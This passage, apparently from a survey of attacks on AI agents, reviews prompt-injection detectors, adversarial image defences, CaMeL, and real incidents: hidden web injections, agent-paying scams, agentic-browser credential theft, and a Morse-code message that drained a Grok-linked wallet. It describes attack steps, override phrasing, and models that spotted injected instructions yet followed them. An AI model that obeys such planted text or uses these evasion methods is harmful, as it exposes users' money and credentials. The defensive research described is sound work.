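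In July 2022 the detector gave inconclusive results for 9,174 pages associated with the 40 brands and sites that phishers imitated most. The researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. The phishers had used crude tricks, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping the logo (20) or leaving out the name (16), and some pages combined several tricks.

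None of this requires gradients, though Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't tell a computed change from a lucky guess by looking at it. In their presentation slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The sample also contains only pages that left the detector unsure. A computed attack that worked well would have made the detector confidently wrong, so the people checking doubtful cases would never have seen it.

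Their second case, Facebook's spam defences, shows why an attack on a classifier may not be enough. A post has to pass four layers. The first checks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for activity unlike that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the post's content, and most of the image classifiers that researchers often attack are in this layer. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get a different response next time. The first layer would probably stop an attacker who needs thousands of quick queries to refine an image.

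The third case is a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the code of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the altered pages had to look exactly like the originals in a browser, and ties went to the team that made fewer queries. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners made 320 queries, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982.

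The winners' attack used the fewest queries, the usual measure of an attack's effort in research. But they were a team of two who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth-placed team probably automated its attack and may have spent the least effort. These details indicate labour only roughly, since the winners made their first submission on day 31 and nobody recorded when they started work.

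In a malware contest the year before, the winning attackers simply embedded each malicious program in another program. All their samples got past all the detectors, including the winning defence, which had stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

### Shown and conjectured causes

Apruzzese and colleagues read papers and Sun and colleagues catalogued attacks, but neither group asked researchers how they had chosen their attacker. Their work therefore shows what researchers focused on, but most explanations of why are conjecture.

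Limited access to systems is the best-supported explanation for researchers' choice of attacker. White-box studies have to use open models or models that the researchers trained themselves. More than 80% of the 88 papers attacked self-made models, and none attacked a system like Facebook's, whose workings are hidden from its users. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that researchers struggle to get permission to test commercial systems. Access almost certainly limits what researchers can test, but it is unknown whether they would choose different attackers if companies gave them permission.

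A second possible cause is that a computer can score some goals automatically. The loss for a pixel attack is a formula, so the search can run unattended. Until recently, a person had to write a persuasive review. This explanation fits the timing of newer work, since adaptive studies such as AdaptiveVPI and ConArtist appeared once language models could rewrite planted text using the results of failed attempts. But companies were also releasing browser agents in those years, which gave researchers another reason to study planted text.

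Shared benchmarks and comparable tables may matter too. Four-fifths of the papers ran their experiments on benchmarks, and with a fixed ε, researchers can show in one table row that a new method beats an old one. Reviewers may reward such comparisons, but the high use of benchmarks doesn't establish this, since researchers may have used them only because they had nothing else. Apruzzese and colleagues also say, without offering data, that reviewers tend to see attacks as more novel than defences.

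People outside the research community may be able to redirect its work. In 2020, a survey found that companies worried more about poisoned training data than about other attacks on AI, and papers on poisoning became more common the next year. Apruzzese and colleagues think the survey caused the rise, but three years of data can't establish that.

Practitioners have their own bias towards attacks that happen at scale. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who argued that computing an adversarial example takes cybercriminals far fewer resources than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no telltale marks. The researcher Battista Biggio replied that his group had only meant to show that some detection methods were weaker than people thought, not to defeat a complete commercial product. Both positions seem reasonable, and they concern different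 attackers.

### Small pixel changes: robust encoders

The standard defence against a norm-bounded attacker is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues wrote as

min over θ of the average of [ max L(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), over all δ in Δ ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Δ for the set of actions available to the attacker, so the training formula includes an assumption about the attacker. At each training step, the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, then trains the model to answer correctly despite the attack.

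A VLM has no single right answer, and running the attack through the whole model at every step would be expensive. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore retrain only the image encoder. They minimise

max ‖φ(*x* + δ) − φ₀(*x*)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where φ₀ is the original encoder and φ is the new one. The new encoder learns to give an altered picture nearly the same vectors that the old encoder gave the clean one. This needs no labels. Because the vectors stay close to the originals, a developer can put the new encoder into an existing VLM such as LLaVA without retraining the rest.

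Schlarmann and colleagues trained image encoders to withstand changes of up to 2/255 and 4/255. With these encoders, their small targeted changes no longer made LLaVA output the attacker's text. The VLM's captions and answers for ordinary pictures got somewhat worse, especially with the encoder trained for the larger limit. The robustness was measured in tests, not guaranteed by a certificate as it can be for some simpler tasks.

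Many recent attacks use perturbations of up to 16/255, several times the limit that these encoders were trained for. This kind of robustness also doesn't hinder an attacker who writes on the picture, because an encoder that represents pictures faithfully will represent a legible "best deal" banner just as faithfully.

Cleaning the image before the model processes it takes less computation. Sun and colleagues tested JPEG compression, among other methods, and found that it removed some attacks completely. One attack altered images and text together and cut a retrieval model's accuracy to 6.6%; compression plus a grammar checker restored it only to about 50%. For jailbreak images, combining compression or a similar clean-up with an output filter reduced the attack success rate to 2.5% or less.

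Sun and colleagues describe their tests as a game in which the attacker responds to the defence, but they ran existing attacks against each defence and compared the results. How well compression works also depends on the attack. Compression barely affected the altered photos that Shi and colleagues made to set off safety filters.

### Recognisable instructions: detectors

If an attacker plants instructions for an agent, a second model can look for them. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) runs such a guard alongside the agent. At each step, the guard receives the user's request, a screenshot and the page's visible text, writes out its reasoning, and answers yes or no. This takes about three seconds, less than the agent needs to choose its next action, so the guard adds no delay.

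A guard model's training data define the attacker it learns to detect. To train two guards, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate web pages on 164 topics and inserted unrelated instructions from a public collection at random positions. The larger guard, with eight billion parameters, detected 98% of attacks on pages of this kind and 88% on VPI-Bench, which was not in its training data. In some of its failures, the guard's reasoning identified the injection early but later dropped it, and the guard classified the page as safe.

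*WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes WebAgentGuard's two lead authors, broadened the assumed attacker's methods and aims. Its dataset contains about 177,000 examples from 709 real web addresses and ten imitation platforms. Attacks appear in the HTML, the screenshot or both, and the attacker's aims range from stealing data to making the agent worse at its task. Harmless examples contain notices and messages in the same places, so that the guard can't treat every pop-up as an attack. After two rounds of ordinary training, an automated attacker rewrites its text until it gets past the guard, and the guard then trains on the successful attacks.

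Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, start from injections on live websites. Perplexity's browser agent had read these pages between September 2025 and September 2026. Each of the 38,675 attacked pages has a clean twin that is otherwise identical, which stops a detector from learning that attacks tend to occur on certain topics or layouts. The training loss for their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, includes the term

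softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

where *f* is the detector's score, *x*⁺ the attacked page and *x*⁻ its twin. The softplus function is a smooth version of "zero if negative, otherwise unchanged", so the detector pays a penalty unless it scores the attacked page higher by about *m*.

| Detector | Attacks it learned from | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebAgentGuard-8B | Unrelated instructions in synthetic pages | 88% of VPI-Bench attacks | 13.1% of steps in harmless tasks, as measured for the WARD paper |
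| WARD-0.8B | Generated attacks with six kinds of goal | 100% of VPI-Bench attacks | 0.26% of steps in the same tasks |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, text version | Mostly injections from live pages | F1 score of 93 to 98 | 1.4% to 7.4% of clean pages |

The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. The rows report results from different tests, so the scores can't be used to rank the detectors.

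False alarms reduce an agent's usefulness the most, and they add up over a task. If an agent reads 30 clean pages and each has an independent 1.4% chance of triggering an alarm, about a third of harmless tasks will be interrupted at least once. At WARD's rate, about one in 13 would be interrupted. General-purpose models did much worse when Chen and colleagues used them as detectors. GPT-6 Astra flagged 14% to 15% of clean pages, which would interrupt nearly every task of that length. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5%, but its F1 score was lower because it missed more attacks.

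### Attacks that the detectors were not built for

An attacker can direct instructions at the guard instead of the agent. Chen and colleagues tested WebAgentGuard by adding a command that told it to ignore its instructions and report that the page was safe. Detection on VPI-Bench rose to 100%, apparently because the command itself looked suspicious. When Cao and colleagues inserted a fake verdict in the guard's own output format, the eight-billion-parameter version's detection rate on VPI-Bench fell from 78% to 51%. (The starting rate was 88% in the first paper and 78% in the second.) WARD caught every such attack, but it had been trained on attacks of the same kind.

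DataSentinel, an older detector, shows how much a result can depend on the test. It gives a model a small secret task along with the suspicious text and flags the text if it distracts the model from that task. In Sun and colleagues' test on text messages, it reduced the success of five standard injections to zero, with 1% false alarms. In Cao and colleagues' tests on web pages, it caught none of the attacks in VPI-Bench or WASP. It missed the VPI-Bench attacks because they are visual and DataSentinel reads only text. WASP's attacks are written in posts and comments, so it must have missed those because of their wording or the web setting.

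*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on web agents by what the attacker can do, collects malicious and harmless samples of text and images, and tests existing detectors on them. Some detectors had moderate to high accuracy on attacks with explicit instructions or visible changes to an image, but they largely missed attacks without explicit instructions or with image changes too small to see.

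The newer detectors have at least part of the same blind spot. None of the four outside benchmarks in the WARD paper contains a computed pixel perturbation. AdaptiveVPI showed that a WARD model also did almost nothing against ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led somewhere harmful. The cause may be its training, in which a validator discarded any generated attack that it did not recognise as a valid malicious injection. This would tend to remove pages where nothing visible is malicious. WebAgentGuard might do no better on such pages, because it strips out the HTML attributes, which hold link destinations.

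BrowseSafe++ filters its attacks in a similar way, even though most come from real websites. Candidate pages had to trigger a classifier or match one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then voted twice each on whether the page contained an instruction meant to redirect an agent, and a page needed four of the six votes to be included. An attack that persuades an agent with a false price and gives no instruction would probably be excluded. The benchmark represents the real attacks that current models can recognise, so its scores are weak evidence about performance on the rest.

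Chen and colleagues found that some models flagged an injection when asked to classify a page, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task on it. When they let an automated attacker revise the injections after each failure, attacks on agents succeeded 79% of the time on average. Some of the same attacks had worked on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged.

### Forced actions: checks before acting

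An action check examines what the agent is about to do, regardless of how the attack got in. For the user who wants a kettle for under $40, the shop's checkout could refuse any payment above that sum. This would stop the seller of the $90 kettle, whether the attack used altered pixels, a pop-up or a false description. It would not stop the rival who writes a damning review, because buying a different kettle is allowed.

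A fixed rule like this works as long as the amount it checks is the amount the shop will charge. Most actions can't be tested so simply, so many defences use a model to judge whether the proposed action serves the user's task. DeAction does this, but it did little to protect computer-use agents from AdaptiveVPI's adapted pages. Clicking a button to prove that one is human looks like a sensible part of almost any task, so comparing the click with the task reveals little.

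Some systems leave the decision to the user. When WebAgentGuard raises an alarm, the software holds the agent's next action, asks the user for permission, and ends the task if the user refuses. The guard alone lowered the agents' success on harmless shopping and map tasks, but success partly recovered when the user could approve a flagged page once. Every page in that experiment was harmless, and the simulated user always approved. Real users would also have to refuse malicious pages, after perhaps a dozen false alarms.

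### Untrusted input: limits on data and permissions

The most pessimistic assumption is that the attacker may control everything the model reads and that the model will obey. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) design for this case in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two language models:

1. The first model sees the user's request but no outside content. It writes a short program that sets out the steps of the task.
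2. The second model reads emails, documents and other untrusted content and extracts the values that the program needs. It cannot use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who is allowed to receive it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy and blocks the call or asks the user if the policy forbids it.

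For the kettle, the program might fetch a list of products, have the second model extract each price and rating, discard anything over $40 and buy the best of the rest. A review containing an instruction to email the user's card number cannot add that step, because the program is already written. Even if the user had asked the agent to send an email, the policy could keep the card number out of it.

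CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so better wording or more attempts don't help the attacker. It requires a correct interpreter, sensible policies and an honest request from the user. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents with tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also uses more computation, and a strict policy can lead to frequent requests for approval.

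CaMeL protects the order of the steps and the movement of data, but it doesn't check whether the data is true. If the seller's altered photo makes the second model read the price as $35, the program will run correctly, treat the kettle as affordable and buy it. Taking the price from the shop's own database would prevent this, though the rival's review could still lower the rating. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent attacks that only make a summary wrong.

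Web agents are harder to protect this way because they often need a page's content before they can choose what to click. Nikolić and colleagues adapt the idea by separating a page's trusted content from the rest.

Sun and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for preferring restrictions on the system to improvements in the model. They borrow a formula for the capacity of a communication channel,

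*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

and read *C* as the harm an attacker can cause, *B* as the range of actions the system permits, and *S*/*N* as the strength of the attack. Suppose that *S*/*N* is 1,000. Halving it with a better model reduces *C* by only about 10%, whereas halving *B* reduces *C* by half. The stronger the attack, the larger this difference becomes.

The conclusion follows from the choice of formula, and nobody has shown that harm from an AI agent follows a law about noisy channels. The argument also depends on what counts as a restriction. Sun and colleagues include safety filters that inspect a model's output, but these are often models themselves, which an attacker can fool. The case for CaMeL is stronger than the argument from the formula, because its interpreter blocks forbidden calls whatever text an attacker writes.

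### Several attackers at once in Google Workspace

Developers of real products don't have to settle on one assumption. In *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Google's security team describes how it protects the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other Workspace programs. Google trains the model on examples of attacks and adds several layers around it. Each makes sense against a different attacker, or against the same attacker at a later stage:

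| Layer | Attacker that it can stop |
|---|---|
| Classifiers screen emails and files for malicious instructions | One whose text resembles known attacks |
| Added reminders tell the model to keep to the user's task | One whose text gets past the classifiers but is not very persuasive |
| The software blocks outside images and removes suspicious links from answers | One who has taken over the answer and wants to send data out or lure the user to another site |
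| The user must confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event | One who has made the assistant propose a harmful action |

Google also notifies users when it has blocked an attack, and links to an explanation. The first two layers rely on a model's judgement, so an attacker who adapts may get past both with the same text. The other two, removing links and showing a confirmation box, work even after the model has been misled because neither requires anyone to spot the original instruction, although the user has to read the confirmation box.

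An email with a false but ordinary-looking statement could pass through every layer of defence. If a supplier writes that an invoice is overdue when it isn't, the assistant may repeat the claim in a summary. The email contains no instruction, the summary contains no link, and no confirmation is required until somebody decides to pay.

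## What attackers of deployed systems have been seen to do

Google can afford several layers of defence, so it doesn't have to guess which attacker will turn up. Smaller developers often do, and so do researchers when they choose a threat model. Reports of real attacks can inform the guess, but they often mix four grades of evidence:

| Grade | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
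| Demonstration on a shipped product | The attack can work on something people use | Whether anyone except researchers has tried it |
| Attempt found in the wild | Somebody outside a laboratory has tried it | Whether any agent read the content, let alone obeyed it |
| Attempt shown to work on a model | Content that somebody really planted can mislead at least one model | Whether it has ever misled an agent in use |
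| Confirmed harm | A victim lost money, data or something else of value | How often this happens |

Tricking a commercial shopping agent into buying the $90 kettle is a demonstration if researchers do it. A review on a real shop's site that gives orders to AI agents is an attempt in the wild. If somebody copied that review into a test shop and a model followed the orders, that would show that the attempt works on a model. Confirmed harm requires a customer who paid for a kettle they didn't want. These grades describe how much is known about an attack, whereas the levels of success in the kettle example describe how far the attack gets.

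### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The most detailed count of attempts comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions. The portion they searched contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

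Phrase searches produce many false matches, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same words. Two reviewers checked the 27,860 matches, judging similar cases together, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

Khodayari and colleagues then searched for the same phrases with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. This added 3,312 injections and brought the total to 15,387, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the 12,075 from the archive are evidence of how common injections are, because the other searches specifically targeted them.

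Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injected texts into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of all the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for random numbers. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Almost the same number of hosts use one non-standard header, so a single shared piece of software or configuration may be responsible for half of the affected sites.

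The reviewers also inferred what each text was for. Some texts have several purposes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 58% |
| Forbid the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% |
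| Promote a product, source, business or job candidate | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

Of the 13 injections aimed at stealing data, nine target the model's own instructions and four target secrets. Only those four resemble the thefts in benchmarks such as VPI-Bench.

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but its usual targets are crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web pages in bulk. A site owner who feeds random numbers to a scraper may only want it to go away. Much of the "offensive" 58% could therefore be self-defence, but the text alone isn't enough to tell.

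### Site owners as attackers

Researchers usually assume that a site's owner is honest, but in the archive most injections came from owners:

| Who placed the text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The site's owner | 9,731 (81%) | 179 (63%) |
| Someone whose job advertisement, listing or similar content the site carries | 2,124 (18%) | 25 (9%) |
| A commenter or forum user | 220 (2%) | 81 (28%) |

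The two columns give different impressions because an owner can put the same line on thousands of pages at once, while a commenter usually affects one. Counted by host, commenters are fairly common. The figures suggest that researchers have neglected an existing conflict between site owners and AI visitors. They don't refute the usual assumption, though, because most of these owners wanted to keep machines away or confuse them, not rob the machines' users.

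The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports a developer's finding that, in December 2026, ordinary requests made through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned instructions for the AI agent running them. The agent was supposed to send back the computer's login name and public internet address, along with its own task and the instructions it was working under.

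The company confirmed this, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such messages as prompts. It blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer got the same text in reply to a single request. The company's admission makes this an unusually well-established attempt, although there is no sign that any agent complied.

In the threat models described earlier, a supplier like this would normally count as trusted. The agent's user had chosen the service and was presumably paying for it. A defence that accepts whatever the service's owner writes would have let the request through.

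Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer among the 10,000 most visited domains and concentrated between ranks 100,000 and one million. This somewhat supports Nikolić and colleagues' argument for trusting large, established sites. Job listings and shopping were exceptions, with higher rates even on some high-ranking sites.

Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of pages containing injections, and 66% of the copies from a year before already contained one. These injections date from October 2024 or earlier, before most browser agents were on sale, so their writers were probably targeting scrapers and chatbots.

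### What an agent would receive

About 70% of the 15,387 injections are in places that a browser never displays, such as comments in a page's code, descriptions meant for search engines, and HTTP headers, which a server sends before the page. About half of all the injections (7,887) are in headers. An agent that reads the HTML would probably never receive those, because headers are not part of the page.

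Another 4,608 injections were inside ordinary page elements. When the researchers opened these pages in January 2026, 2,703 of the injections were hidden by tricks such as tiny or pale text, and 1,583 were gone. People could see only 236, or 1.5% of all the injections. An agent working from screenshots could have read few of the others.

To find out whether the texts work, Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and gave the pages containing them to 13 models, with a request for a summary. Each model received each page in four forms, which makes 5,200 trials:

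| Form of the page | Model followed the injection | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with all code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8% (24 of 300 answers), for the three small models reading plain text. Across all trials, models followed the injection 81 times, or 1.6%.

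Khodayari and colleagues think that page structure helps because it shows the model that text was hidden. Without the code, a concealed command looks like an ordinary sentence. Some of the improvement is misleading, since HTML and full responses are long and some models ran out of room before answering. But counting only completed answers raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%. The snapshot did equally well with few such failures, so structure probably does help.

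In six trials, the model pointed out the injected malicious instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates come from crude texts and a harmless task, and the models had no tools that could do damage. The trials also weighted the 100 texts equally, regardless of how often each appeared on the web. An agent that has already accepted a job involving payments or emails might obey more or less often. AdaptiveVPI's pop-ups, which researchers designed to work on agents, succeeded about 90% of the time against a small model without defences. The low success rates of the planted texts from 2025 therefore reflect the writers' limited effort at least as much as the models' resistance.

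### Pranks, advertisements and a 32% rise

Google searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It looked for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious text was out of place on the page, and checked the results by hand. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI visitors away. One site tried to lure AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Some owners only wanted AI summaries of their page to include useful context.

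A few texts were attempts to steal data or delete files. Google saw little use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that most of the writers were individuals experimenting or playing pranks.

Google also repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the underlying counts, so the number of injections is unknown. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents get more capable and attackers automate their work.

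The two searches mostly agree, but both used phrase lists on the same archive and would tend to miss the same things, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent searches would be.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, which describes twelve cases from the web traffic that the company's products inspect. They include pages that try to make an agent buy running shoes, take out a paid subscription or send $5,000 to the attacker's account.

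The most elaborate case Unit 42 found was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", detected in December 2025. Its page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI reviewer that the advertisement had already passed inspection. Many of them hid or disguised the text in a different way, and the attacker had labelled the methods in the code, as if working through a list. The attacker clearly wanted money, but Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack got past a deployed advertising checker.

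Unit 42 grades severity by the attacker's intent because it can rarely see whether an attack worked. It therefore rates a hidden comment on a small website that tells an AI to delete its database as "critical". Google found similar commands and thought them unlikely to succeed. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees only "critical" could easily mistake an attempt for a successful attack.

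The two sources also differ on visibility. Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its injections as visible text, compared with 1.5% in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. Half of that collection consists of headers, which by itself would lower the visible share. Unit 42 gives no total, and the teams collected and classified their cases differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share of injections that people can see.

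### Planted pages that made models pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the summer of 2026, describes two campaigns that Zscaler, another security company, found on the web. Zscaler went further than the searches by also testing the campaigns on 26 models.

In the payment scam, the attacker disguised a web page as documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text said that AI agents needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and the page let them pay by card or with a small transfer of cryptocurrency. The attacker repeated the claim in the page's structured data, a machine-readable description that some agents may trust more than ordinary text. The attacker also filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the software would find it.

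Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and used no real money. Four of the 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The price was small enough that a rule blocking payments above $40 would have allowed the payment, but a rule that asks the user about every payment might have stopped it.

The other campaign used a copy of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text telling models to treat the copy as the official site. Results depended on what else the model had read:

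- With the real DeBank site available for comparison, no model accepted the fake.
- With other web pages but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With the fake page alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

Zscaler's tests show that text from real attackers works on some models under test conditions, although Zscaler says they show "measurable real-world impact". The scam's cryptocurrency account had received money, but in larger amounts than the page asked for, so Zscaler suspects those payments came from earlier scams.

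The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in an international database of AI incidents, reports that the campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's account identifies no victim. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database would record harm where the original evidence shows only an attempt and a sandbox test.

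Combining cases from different reports also risks double counting. The running-shoe site in Unit 42's report also appears in Zscaler's list of sites linked to the payment scam, so the two reports partly describe the same attacker.

### Demonstrations on shipped browsers

An agentic browser has a model, built in or added as an extension, that can read pages and often act on them. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven of them in January and February of that year. The same-origin policy is a browser rule that stops a page from one site from reading or changing a page from another. For example, it keeps a malicious site in one tab from reading your bank balance in another.

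An agent can undermine this rule because it reads pages on the user's behalf. Suppose a news page displays another company's advertisement in a frame. The browser stops the advertisement from reading the rest of the page, but an agent asked for a summary may read both. The advertisement could contain instructions to type what the agent has read into a form that goes to the advertiser. The attacker then needs to control only the advertisement, and the browser's protection depends on the agent resisting the injection.

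ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents access to frames from other sites. Brave, Edge, Firefox and Atlas without agent mode did not. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that appeared on screen only as dots.

The researchers carried out the full theft only on Atlas, and only after asking the agent to do what the page instructed, a request a victim would be unlikely to type. Claude, Comet and Gemini refused the same request. For these three, the researchers showed that a successful injection could cross from one site to another, but did not demonstrate one. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington.

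Some risks do not require injection. Several of the browsers remember what they have read on earlier pages, so a false phone number from a fake bank site could later reappear as the answer to an innocent question. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found that these browsers often violate the same-origin policy by moving data between sites, both under attack and in ordinary use.

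*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a June 2026 attack that the security company LayerX called BioShocking. LayerX tested it on six agentic browsers and extensions, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. It built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once an agent treated the normal rules as suspended, the game directed it to copy login credentials from the user's private code repository. All six agents copied the credentials and passed them to the attacker.

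The credentials were a harmless test file, and Mascellino doesn't give the number of attempts, so the result shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. But Claude and Comet had both refused the Washington researchers' crude request a few months earlier, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner had warned that those refusals didn't rule out a better attack, such as this one.

LayerX reported that OpenAI fixed the problem and that Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller companies did not reply. LayerX, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against such attacks, so they have a reason to look for alarming cases. That doesn't make the cases false, and the browser makers can easily check LayerX's.

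Brave's faint-text attack and Trail of Bits' image-scaling attack belong with these demonstrations, because both worked on shipped products but were developed by researchers rather than criminals.

### A confirmed loss

In May 2026, an attacker took about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that a service called Bankr had created the wallet automatically and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value at $150,000 to $200,000.

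The attack seems to have worked like this:

1. The attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked the ability to transfer money.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok on X in Morse code.
3. Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply, which also mentioned Bankr's bot.
4. The bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the money.

The loss is better established than the attacker's method. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* notes that the attacker's message had been deleted and that its account of the wording relies on other people's posts. Bankr's founder said about 80% of the money came back and the rest was in dispute.

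This attacker needed only a public account and some knowledge of how two bots interacted, not model weights, altered pixels or control over a web page. The attack falls between a jailbreak and an indirect injection, because the attacker addressed Grok openly, as any user can, and translating Morse code breaks no safety rule. The harm came from the second bot, which could not distinguish a translation from an order. Training Grok to refuse harmful requests would have done little to prevent the theft, but requiring a person to approve large transfers would probably have stopped it.

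### Practitioners before agents

Grosse and colleagues' survey of practitioners provides evidence about who could attack AI systems, not who has. They compared the threat models behind the six most studied kinds of attack on AI with how companies used AI, including who could access the models, training data and outputs. Each threat model applied somewhere in practice, although researchers often gave the attacker more access than outsiders had.

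The survey dates from 2023, before most companies used agents, so it is of limited use for understanding attacks on them. Companies then could keep strangers away from a model by controlling who could query it or supply its data. But a web agent reads what strangers have written, so an attacker can reach the model without any access to the company. The survey is still relevant to attackers who need a model's weights or thousands of queries, although public encoders have made these attacks easier too.

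### What a search for phrases cannot find

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound on explicit, text-based injections. Several kinds of attack would escape their search and Google's:

| What the search misses | Why | A known example |
|---|---|---|
| Computed changes to pixels | The picture contains no words to match | Altered watch photo (researchers only) |
| Words inside a picture | The search reads the page's text and code, not its images | Faint text that took over Comet (researchers only) |
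| New, disguised or foreign wording | It isn't on the list of phrases | Morse code message to Grok |
| False statements without a command | They look like ordinary content | Planted facts in ConArtist (researchers only) |
| Social media, private pages and email | Common Crawl mostly doesn't collect them | Also the message to Grok, posted on X |
| Replies to software rather than web pages | Common Crawl doesn't collect them either | Alibaba Cloud's error messages |
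| Pages that show the injection only to agents | The archive's crawler gets a clean version | None here, but Khodayari and colleagues raise the possibility |

Both web searches would have missed two of the best-documented cases of 2026. The location and the wording of the theft from Grok's wallet would each have hidden it from the searches. A developer discovered Alibaba Cloud's messages by reading an error reply closely. The searches are good at counting crude texts on public pages, but an attacker with money at stake has reasons to avoid both.

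The searches provide no evidence about how common pixel attacks are. Because the searches look for phrases, they would find no altered product photos even if thousands of sellers had uploaded them.

Incident reports are slightly better evidence, because a victim might notice something. But an attack that uses an altered image would be hard to recognize. If an altered product photo led an agent to buy the wrong kettle, the user would probably blame the agent and return the kettle, because the photo looks normal, the listing contains no suspicious text, and agents make such mistakes without being attacked. The loss would also be too small to attract investigators, unlike a theft of $150,000.

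### Pixel attacks on deployed models

Researchers have demonstrated pixel attacks on deployed models, such as the altered photos of the watch and the panda, without harming anyone. Khodayari and colleagues, Google, Unit 42 and Zscaler describe no computed pixel changes in their accounts of real attackers, and neither do the reports on Alibaba Cloud and Grok's wallet.

The closest observed case to the image attacks studied in research comes from the "military glasses" scam. One of its 24 attempts drew the hidden text onto a canvas, an area of the page that holds an image, so the words existed only as pixels. Unit 42 points out that some AI systems would still read the text from the image. The scammer therefore tried to deliver instructions through pixels, but as ordinary words, which required neither gradients nor a limit on how far the colours could change.

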